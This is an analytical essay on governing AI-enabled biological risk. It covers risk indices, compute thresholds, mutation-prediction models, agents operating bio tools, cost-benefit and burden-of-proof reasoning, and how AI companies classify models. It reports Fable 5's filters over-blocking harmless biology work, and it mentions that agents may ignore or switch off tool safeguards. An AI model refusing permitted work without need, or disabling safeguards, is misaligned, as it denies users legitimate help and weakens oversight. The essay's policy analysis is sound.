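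Including availability makes sense if the aim is to estimate risk, since a tool that nobody can obtain does little harm. But it means that a Red rating reflects availability as well as capability. If a developer restricted access to a dangerous tool, its rating could fall while the tool remained as powerful as before, and a leak would quickly reverse the improvement.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index also keeps the names of the rated tools private. This is reasonable, because a public ranking of the most dangerous free software would help people who want to misuse it, but it also means outsiders can't check the ratings. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that should help somewhat, with public summaries, fuller assessments for governments and a calculator that developers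 can use to rate their own models.

### What the models could and could not design

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found less cause for concern. The committee considered three harmful uses in order of difficulty and judged how much current biological tools would help with each.

| Use | The committee's judgement in 2025 | Evidence since |
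|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Possible, but any harm would probably stay local | Protein design tools have become faster and more capable |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Limited: tools may model very specific features, but data are too scarce | Mixed |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No tool could do it, and no suitable training data were known to exist | AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria |

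The last row has become outdated the fastest. In January 2026, Zakaria reported that researchers had used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. The committee's statement that no tool could design a virus, taken literally, is now wrong.

However, the committee was mainly worried about viruses that could cause an epidemic, and bacteriophages don't infect people. Predicting how a virus will spread through a population is also much harder than predicting whether it will kill bacteria in a dish, and it requires data that the committee could not find. So the result removes one reason for reassurance (that whole viral genomes were too complicated for AI to write), but the lack of data for predicting spread is still a reason for reassurance.

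Recent findings on the middle row point in different directions. In the spring, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) found that large biological models still generalised poorly, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. In October, *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) reported that leading language-model agents already had "substantial capacity" for high-risk mutation design. A strength of the benchmark is that it scores designs against known biological effects rather than using another AI model to grade them. Both findings may be right, because AI could do well where the answers are known and still do badly on unfamiliar viruses, where Teran's experts saw the weakness.

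One group of experts found 13 tools needing action while another found current tools very limited because the two groups were answering different questions. The Index compared tools with one another to decide which deserved attention first, while the committee asked whether any could produce a pandemic threat. A tool can be the most worrying of its kind and still be far from able to produce such a threat.

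Because its conclusions would become outdated, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which a specified development triggers a specified assessment. For example, if someone assembles good data linking viral sequences to how outbreaks spread, officials should check for new models of transmissibility. Data come first because models can't be trained without them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on a public database of about 200,000 structures determined by experiment.

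In an August 2026 follow-up, *From capability uplift to capability governance*, Luhachack, Connell and Berger extend the idea to genome-scale models, AI agents and automated laboratories, which had gone from prospects to early demonstrations in little more than a year. They suggest what to evaluate and which controls to consider when each development appears. They acknowledge that their examples don't establish validated thresholds and that the scheme can't determine how severe, likely or tolerable a risk is. The scheme is a good way to decide when to evaluate, but it leaves open how to respond to the results.

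### What a limit on computing power would catch

The 2023 US executive order avoided deciding which capabilities are dangerous by basing its reporting requirement on the number of operations used in training. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations, lower than the threshold for general-purpose models.

A common rule of thumb shows which models that covers. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model) and each unit of data:

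operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of data

A model with about 1.9 billion parameters is small by the standards of language models, but training it on all nine trillion base pairs in Evo 2's training data would reach 10^23 operations, if each base pair counts as one unit of data.

So the rule would have covered Evo 2 if the order had still been in force when the model came out in February 2025. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes that precaution, and that researchers have hardly studied how further training could change such models. The count of training operations would be practically the same with or without the viral data.

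The models the rule would miss are a more serious problem. Teran reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks, and a small model trained only on the right viral data might need a tiny fraction of 10^23 operations. The word "mainly" leaves another gap. Suppose a company trains a general model with 10^25 operations and uses a tenth of them on biological sequences. That is 10^24 operations on biology, ten times the limit, but the biological rule doesn't apply because the model is trained mainly on other data.

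The number also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^23 operations at first would take an eighth of that after three years. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) treats 10^23 as a marker of the frontier at the time and recommends that officials revise it regularly.

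The order required only a report, so covering a few harmless models meant only some paperwork for their developers. Missing dangerous models mattered more, and the Center's own proposal would reduce those misses by also calling for scrutiny of any model whose developer claimed it had a capability of concern, or that was trained on highly sensitive biological data.

Relying on developers' claims would probably work better than it sounds for academic models, because scientists who want to publish have to explain what their model is good at. But a careless developer could say nothing, and the approach would do little about a company that kept its model private.

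### A model that predicts viral mutations

A model that predicts how mutations change a virus, including which ones would help it escape people's existing immunity, could help vaccine makers prepare for a variant before it arrives. Carter and Butchello use a similar tool as their leading example of the problem, because insight into how deadly a virus is, or how easily it spreads, could also help someone design a more harmful one.

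Suppose a university team has trained a small specialised biological model, found that its predictions match laboratory measurements well, and plans to publish the weights.

| Approach | What it depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pannu and colleagues' list | The ability, with priority for pandemic-scale harm | High priority for testing if the model works on human viruses |
| Global Risk Index | Misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability | Probably Red |
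| National Academies' if-then strategy | What the data and the model can support | Assess it, and watch for attempts to modify pathogens |
| US rule on computing power | Number of training operations | Nothing to report |
| Carter and Butchello's access levels | Misuse-relevant capability and type of access | Probably vetted users only |

The classification in the second row is fairly secure, because RAND lists predicting immune-evading mutations in pandemic pathogens as an example of what several Red tools can do. The first row is less clear than it looks. Immune evasion appears in both of Pannu and colleagues' categories, and the model belongs in the more urgent one only if it enhances evasion in humans. Their entry also refers to designing such changes, while this model only predicts their effects. Someone could argue that this difference excludes the model, but that would be a mistake,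 because in practice an accurate enough predictor gives a designer much of what they need.

All the approaches except the count of operations identify the same ability as the problem, but they differ on whether to act on it now or keep watching. A developer who read only the Academies' 2025 assessment could easily conclude that the model was too limited to worry about.

A better test might not settle which capabilities count as dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security observes that a benchmark for vaccine developers would measure the danger equally well. It describes how the developers of ESM3, a protein model, compared a version trained on worrying viral proteins with one trained without them. Leaving the proteins out made the model worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations without unduly harming its work on other proteins, which is encouraging as a safeguard. But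 a vaccine researcher studying those viruses would have wanted the lost accuracy, and any threshold based on accuracy will catch the most useful vaccine models first.

A chatbot's filter may be able to tell a student's question from an attacker's. With a specialised biological model, both would submit the same sequence and get the same numbers, so the remaining option is to control who uses the model. Carter and Butchello propose doing this with four levels of risk. Developers would openly release only models at the lowest level, and users of any other model would have to show that they were legitimate. The checks could be lighter if people used the model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and keep the protections switched on.

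Google DeepMind already does something like this with AlphaFold 3, though not only for safety. Anyone can use a hosted version, while academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights. The main drawback of such schemes is that checks tend to favour people at well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello want criteria that legitimate researchers can meet in a wide range of circumstances, which matters a good deal if the developer doesn't know the laboratory facing a new outbreak.

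### When an agent runs the tool

Until recently, the difficulty of using biological models was an unintended safeguard. Users have to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the data, write scripts and interpret the output. AI agents can increasingly do these things for them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects people to start taking their biology questions to agents.

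The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) brings together the worries about chatbots and biological models. Agents make advanced tools easier to use, and combining the two may also increase the worst possible harm by helping experts design things they could not before.

An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose a design tool would make a successful attack five times as deadly, but only one capable attacker in a hundred can operate it. Averaged over all of them, the tool raises expected harm by 4%. If an agent enables half of them to operate it, half the successful attacks become five times as deadly, and expected harm is three times what it was without the tool. The agent need not supply any biological knowledge that the tool's developers lacked. Someone who tested the agent alone would find little wrong, and someone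 who assessed the tool alone might reasonably have assumed that it would remain too difficult for most attackers to use.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven leading language models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool would perform a given function. They did worse when they had to work out from a realistic scenario which function was needed.

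The agents then tried simple tasks with two real tools, one that predicts immune evasion and one that designs proteins. They could operate both, but most could not do so every time. Many failures came from mishandling data or working poorly without supervision. Giving an agent more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict which instructions would work.

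General improvements in AI tend to fix problems such as data handling without any work on biology. Teran reports that general coding agents have already made biological software more accessible than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 did.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the leading closed models often declined tasks involving viral proteins, or an external filter stopped them. These safeguards protect against misuse of those models but not of open-weight agents, and Teran's interviewees complained that they often get in the way of legitimate research. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that capable coding agents weaken both language-model refusals and the filtering of training data, and recommends several layers of defence, including those two and others.

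The Frontier Model Forum is similarly doubtful about safeguards built into individual biological tools, because an agent may ignore them or switch them off. It wants evaluators to test agents and tools together. This is sensible, but it is unclear who would do it. An AI company can test its agent only with the tools that exist at the time, and new ones appear constantly. A university team that publishes a tool next month will probably not know which agents people will use to run it, and the company's earlier results will not cover it.

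## How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

Better tests of agents and tools would make estimates of risk more accurate but would not show how much risk to accept. The invented regulators of Brell and Corvia agreed on every fact and still wrote different rules, because one would accept 5 added deaths a year and the other only 0.5. A real regulator would have to defend a number like that, for example by comparing the harm a safeguard prevents with its cost.

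### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth having when

added probability × loss × effectiveness > cost

The added probability is how much the model raises the yearly chance of a disaster. The loss is the number of people the disaster would kill, and the effectiveness is the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes. The cost has to be in the same unit as the loss, so any money, delayed research or unanswered questions must be converted into a number of lives.

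Take a disaster that would kill one million people and a safeguard that removes half of the added risk.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard, in lives | Worth having if the added probability is above | Decision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 5,000 a year | Adopt it |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 a year | Do without it |

Two bodies can both put the added probability at 1 in 1,000, and so expect the safeguard to save 500 lives a year, yet disagree about adopting it without either making a mistake. One adopts it because its threshold is 100 lives a year, and the other refuses because its threshold is 10,000.

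Some of the gap between 100 and 10,000 could come from disagreement about facts, such as how many patients would die because a drug arrived late, and research could narrow that disagreement. But even if the bodies agreed on which projects the safeguard would delay and how much money it would cost, they would still have to decide how many deaths it must prevent to be worthwhile, and no experiment can settle that. A body that cares a great deal about free inquiry, or that counts future patients as heavily as present ones, will judge the same delays more harmful.

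The disagreement affects the decision only if one body puts the safeguard's downside above 500 lives and the other puts it below. Bodies that put it at 100 and 400 lives would both adopt the safeguard, even though their value judgments differ by a factor of four.

### Rare catastrophes

The rule counts a million deaths in one pandemic the same as a million separate deaths spread over many years. Some regulators of dangerous industries count large accidents more heavily. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold each time the deaths go up tenfold, whereas a regulator who cared only about expected deaths would reduce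 it tenfold.

Nobody could apply that formula to pandemics, because for a million deaths it would allow a probability of only one in a quadrillion a year. An event that rare would probably not have happened once since the universe began. A milder aversion is workable. If the second body counted each death in a catastrophe as ten ordinary deaths, it would adopt the safeguard at probabilities above 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 50. It would still refuse at 1 in 1,000 unless it counted each death as more than twenty.

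The argument for giving catastrophes extra weight is that they do damage that a death toll leaves out. Hospitals and governments can fail, and some losses are permanent. But dying in a pandemic is no worse for the person who dies than dying of an untreated disease. A government that pays more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than a death from cancer will save fewer people overall. The best compromise is probably to count every death equally and add an explicit estimate of the other damage, which others can dispute.

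How analysts treat speculative worst cases can matter even more. An average loss of about a million lives could mean that 99 attacks in 100 would kill 1,000 people each and one would kill 100 million. Nearly all of the average comes from that one case. An analyst who left it out as too speculative would put the average loss at 1,000, and the first body's line would move from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5.

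### How many deaths count as severe

Official definitions of severe harm differ widely. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 has killed over seven million people by the official count, about 140,000 times the figure in SB 53.

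The decision rule gives an idea of what each cut-off is useful for. The table again assumes that the safeguard removes half of the added risk.

| Deaths in one incident | Line if the safeguard costs 100 lives | Line if it costs 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 incidents a year | 400 incidents a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 50 a year |
| 7 million | 1 in 35,000 a year | 1 in 350 a year |

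Incidents that each killed 50 people would have to happen several times a year to justify even the cheaper safeguard. A cut-off of 50 deaths therefore suits cheap duties, such as writing a safety plan or reporting an incident, but would be a poor reason on its own to withhold a model. A cut-off at the scale of COVID-19 suits the most expensive responses, but a company that used only that cut-off would ignore an attack that killed 100,000 people.

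Any cut-off also produces odd results near the line. Ten attacks that killed 40 people each would kill 400, yet none would count under a limit of 50 deaths per incident. And a cut-off doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

### Medical research and false alarms

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it had to weigh lost benefits against prevented harm. Its filters sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted at the launch that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

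The filters frustrated users including Patro, a genomics researcher who maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to plan how to translate the program from one programming language to another. The filters rejected the request immediately, although it was a software job and Patro had done similar ones with Anthropic's weaker models. Patro eventually finished the rewrite, so the filters wasted some time and lost some goodwill but did not deprive science of a tool. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

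In August, Anthropic retrained the filters, and in its tests biology questions then triggered about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the earlier strictness. Its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and dangerous work can look just like medicine. For example, making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins. A broad filter also let Anthropic release the model for other kinds of work weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a precise one.

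Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless because it considers missing a weapons project much worse than blocking a request by mistake, but users like Patro see only the mistaken blocks.

Someone more worried than Anthropic could object to the August change. The 85% figure measures how often the filters trigger, and the announcement gives no matching figure for dangerous requests that now get through. Anthropic says only that the new filters still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise their work as ordinary research, and a narrower filter makes this easier.

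Made-up numbers can show how much the annoyance should count. Suppose the old filters wrongly blocked 850,000 requests a month that the new ones allow, and each block wasted ten minutes. That would waste about 194 years of people's time each year. If 40 wasted years are as bad as one death, this is as bad as about five deaths a year. The old filters would then be worth keeping if they reduced the yearly probability of a disaster that would kill a million people by as little as 5 in a million.

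Lost research is therefore a strong argument against a broad filter, much stronger than annoyance. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* reports that the number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012, a total fall of more than 99%. A model that reversed even a little of this decline could save a great many people.

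The August change did little for that kind of research. Patients, students and doctors got more answers, but Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work. Anthropic removed many of the less disruptive false alarms but kept the most disruptive ones, which are also the hardest to tell apart from real danger. The company knew what its customers were missing. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results the company obtained with its Mythos and Opus models, and notes that its most capable model was still blocking life science research.

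Vetted access can reduce this loss. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme the company is setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites them to apply through a verification scheme. In the earlier example, if vetting cut the second body's loss from 10,000 lives to 400, that body would adopt the safeguard at 1 in 1,000 and so agree with the first body without changing its values.

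### People who bear the risk and gain nothing

Adding up lives saved and lives lost ignores whether the people who benefit are the same people who are put at risk. A pandemic could reach someone who has never used an AI system and lives in a country where the new medicines will arrive late or not at all. Many people think it is worse to expose such a person to a risk than to expose a customer who chose to take it.

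Existing rules make some allowance for who bears a risk. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, and note that US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where they put vulnerable people at risk, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons. These rules work because the danger is tied to a place. The US nuclear regulator, for example, considers the risk to individuals within one mile of a power plant and to the population within 50 miles. For AI, the affected area may have to be the whole world, and it is impossible to ask eight billion people for consent.

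Another way to protect people who gain nothing is to limit the risk to each person. Many regulators set the limit at a 1 in a million chance of death a year. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people, spread evenly over the world's population, gives each person about a 1 in 8 million annual chance of dying from it. That is well within the usual limit, even though the expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year. Individual limits work well for a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but they permit a very large number of expected deaths when everyone shares the danger.

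A more radical position is that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing the risk. Prohibition makes sense for these weapons, which have no benefits worth protecting, but it is much harder to extend to everything that might help someone make one. If any added risk were intolerable, governments would have to ban microbiology textbooks as well as language models, so people who favour an absolute line still have to say how much help crosses it.

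### The argument from inductive risk

An argument the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953 implies that scientists cannot settle even whether a model is dangerous without making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal impurity than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is an ethical judgement, so scientists cannot choose the standard of proof from the evidence alone. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion from limited evidence.

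The argument has a simple mathematical form. It is best to treat a model as dangerous if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If calling a safe model dangerous is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the threshold for calling a model dangerous is a 50% chance that it is. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two scientists who both think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous could therefore classify it differently, each correctly by their own standard, because they disagree about how much worse a miss is.

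Laboratory trials contain a hidden choice of this kind. By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time, which protects against false alarms. But at the success rates that occurred, the large trial with novices would have missed a doubling in the odds of success 64% of the time. A reader who takes "no significant effect" to mean "safe" is therefore guarding against false alarms far more carefully than against misses. That is reasonable in most of science, where a false discovery wastes other people's time, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to release a model that might help cause an epidemic.

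Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others act on that, without accepting or rejecting it themselves. In the example of the two bodies, the scientist who estimated 1 in 1,000 did not need to know what either body thought a safeguard should cost. Righetti's risk model works much like this, because readers can apply their own risk tolerance to its estimates.

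Jeffrey's division of labour works only if scientists report probabilities in a usable form, and companies often don't. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, records the company's view that the catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". That could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives at the first probability and one life at the second, so a safeguard whose burden is equivalent to losing 100 lives would be justified only at the first.

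Defenders of Rudner's argument have two answers to Jeffrey. Rudner himself pointed out that a scientist who reports that "the probability is 1 in 1,000" must still decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion well enough. And Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements enter much earlier, for example when toxicologists classify ambiguous tissue samples. People who evaluate AI systems similarly have to decide whether a protocol with one doubtful step has failed, which experts to ask, and when to stop looking for a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

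Jeffrey is right about the last step. Virologists have no special knowledge of how many deaths a year's delay in cancer research is worth, and they should not have to build their own answer into an estimate. But the estimate will never be free of values, as the other side rightly argues. Scientists should therefore publish the classifications they doubt and how much the result changes if those are reversed, so that people with different values can redo the calculation.

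### Numerical limits in other industries

Aviation and nuclear regulators faced the same problem decades ago and set numerical risk limits. Koessler and colleagues collected the limits in the table.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
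| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Between the upper and lower limits, many regulators require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" meant ten times, a safeguard that saved 500 lives a year would be compulsory at any cost up to the equivalent of 5,000 lives a year. The second body could still refuse the safeguard whose cost it put at 10,000, but it would have to accept many others that a simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject.

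The British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths. Differences between lorries and tunnels may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Few regulators seem to have derived their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits, and most appear to have reviewed and copied what other industries or countries used. Both countries have a standard even though they don't share a tolerance for risk.

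Shipping regulators tried to be more systematic. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI in biology, because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the revenue of the company whose model helped to make it.

Other industries' numerical limits are also hard to transfer to AI. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths is ten times the yearly probability that is unacceptable for 1,000 deaths under the British transport rule, and a million times the Swiss limit for the same number of deaths. Yet this risk falls within the usual limit on risk to an individual. A government that wanted to copy another industry could find a precedent for almost any decision.

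Whoever sets a limit also has to specify what it covers. US rocket launches once had three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. An AI limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If twenty developers each added a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, each would meet a company-level limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they would add about 1 in 500.

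The biggest difference is how well engineers can check whether they have met the target. Jackson and colleagues describe how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures and gave each one a probability. This works when people can list in advance how a machine might fail. A general-purpose model can be misused in ways that nobody has listed, and there are almost no past biological attacks to check an estimate against. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed leaned towards using other industries' limits to justify limits for AI, but agreed slightly more strongly that those limits might not be applicable.

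### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk thresholds despite the poor estimates. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. The company tests its models against this threshold in the usual way. The unreliable estimate is needed only once, to set the threshold, rather than under pressure for every release.

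Righetti estimated that an AI system that enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus, and helped with planning, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. If a government would tolerate a tenth of that increase, or about 1 in 1,200 a year, the capability threshold would be an extra 1% of graduates. This assumes, as a simplification, that risk rises in proportion to the number of capable graduates.

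A government could easily choose a tolerance so strict that no affordable trial could show whether a model met it, a difficulty that the word "significant" conceals. Righetti assumes that 1% of graduates could make a virus without AI, so a trial would have to distinguish 1% from 2%. By the usual standards, that takes more than 2,000 people in each group. The largest public trial so far had 153 people in total.

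The main advantage of this approach is that somebody has to state the tolerance before a company is under pressure to release a finished model. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company was being ten times as strict about cyberattacks as about biology. Some thresholds might also loosen. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold needlessly strict.

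A company that can no longer adjust its tolerance still has a reason to adjust its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different outside experts about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. That is sensible, but it restores some of the flexibility that the thresholds were supposed to remove.

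In a survey by Schuett and colleagues that scored agreement from −2 to 2, experts outside the private sector moderately favoured basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (average 0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). The survey doesn't show why. Private-sector experts may know better how weak risk estimates are, or they may not want their companies to publish a number of deaths they consider acceptable.

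### Who has standing to choose

Companies now make most of these choices, though they are badly placed to do so because they earn money from releasing a model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an epidemic. In the same survey, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest agreement of all 98. A company might be too lax when a competitor is about to release a similar model. Concern for its reputation can also make it too cautious, because an attack that used its model would be a scandal, but nobody will blame it for a drug that arrives five years late.

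Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to define tolerable risk, and better incentives than companies. Governments also know things about hostile groups that companies don't. But companies know more about their models, so a regulator working alone may set a limit that nobody can test.

The surveyed experts did not want governments to decide alone either (average score −0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Support was highest for input from academic and research institutions (1.43) and lowest for input from the public (0.66), partly because some experts thought the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute much. Lack of technical knowledge is a good reason to let specialists estimate probabilities, but a poor reason to let them decide how much risk is tolerable, since a professor's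 view of how many deaths would justify slowing down medical research should count for no more than a bus driver's. The survey covered thresholds of every kind, though, and the experts' preference makes more sense for capability thresholds.

One reason to add people to such a panel is that they would improve its estimates. Edward You represented the FBI when the US government wrote its 2010 guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the participants were experts in biology, public health, policy, national security and the DNA industry. They knew how to identify worrying sequences but did much less to understand customers' intentions, and he would now invite people who understand logistics and the relations between buyers and sellers. Patients waiting for a treatment, or people in countries with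 weak health systems, would also have a claim to a seat, even if they knew nothing that the experts did not, because they would live with the result.

A national government can overrule a company, as the US government did in June 2026. Patro recounts that it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos three days after Fable's release. Anthropic could not verify every user's citizenship, so it withdrew the models until the government lifted the controls after a couple of weeks of negotiations. But no government can consent to a pandemic risk on behalf of other countries. If the United States accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic in return for faster drug development, people in Kenya and Peru share the risk without a vote. Their governments can ban the model at home, but their people would then lose its benefits and gain almost no protection from an epidemic that began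 elsewhere.

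## Acting when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed

At present, each company decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. The evidence is often too worrying to clear a model but too weak to show that it is dangerous. The decision then depends on whether the company has to show that the model is under the threshold or someone has to show that it is over.

### Failing to prove safety does not prove danger

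The table shows how a company that treats 90% certainty as proof would classify three models under each burden of proof.

| Chance that the model is over the threshold | What the company can prove | Classification if it must prove the model is under | Classification if it must prove the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under | Under | Under |
| 40% | Neither | Over | Under |
| 95% | Over | Over | Over |

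The burden of proof changes the answer only for the model in the middle row, but many of the leading models of the past two years belong there. When a company classifies such a model as over the threshold, it does so as a precaution because it can't rule out that the model is dangerous, even though it hasn't found that it is.

Each burden of proof implies a view about which mistake is worse. By the formula in the argument from inductive risk, acting on a 10% chance of danger makes sense if missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one. Waiting for 90% makes sense only if restricting a safe model is nine times as bad as missing a dangerous one. That would be very hard to defend if the restriction were a filter on virology questions, but easier if it were a halt to all of a company's work. The right burden of proof therefore depends partly on what happens to a model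 that crosses the threshold.

### The first precautionary classifications

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If nobody could make that case, the stronger safeguards applied. Anthropic chose this burden of proof seven months before it needed it.

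In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help described in the company's lower threshold, even after the trials, expert red-teaming and virology tests reported in its *System card* (2025). It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of safeguards that includes filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

Better evidence did not resolve the doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In August 2026, 15 months after adopting the classification as a precaution, Anthropic still described itself as acting as though its models had crossed the lower threshold, according to the investment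 platform Webull.

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold, but would treat it as High anyway.

By contrast, Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's lower threshold. There are at least three possible explanations. The model may have been less helpful with biology than its competitors. Google DeepMind may have required proof that its model was dangerous, while the other two required proof that theirs were safe. Or the difference may come from the threshold, which requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could give a novice a lot of help without reaching it.

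The three labels alone don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was the safest of the three models. The labels would be the same if all three models were equally capable and the companies differed only in how they handled doubt.

### Later classifications

The companies have since had to classify much stronger models.

| Model | Date | The company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Treated as over the lower threshold, judged below the upper |
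| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Treated as over the lower threshold, with tests meant to rule out the upper |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Released with the lower threshold's safeguards, judged below the upper |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Judged over the lower threshold and below the upper, with protections for both |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as over the lower threshold, judged below the upper |
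| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Judged below the upper threshold |

As a precaution, Anthropic now applies the lower threshold's protections by default to new models at the public frontier, so it has little reason to find out whether any of them has crossed that threshold. The company explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place, and that it has instead put its effort into better tests for the upper threshold.

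This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it makes the classification much less informative. A model that just missed being cleared gets the same label as one that could guide a novice through every stage of an attack. Anthropic treated both Opus 4 and Opus 5 as over the lower threshold, which doesn't show whether the danger grew between them.

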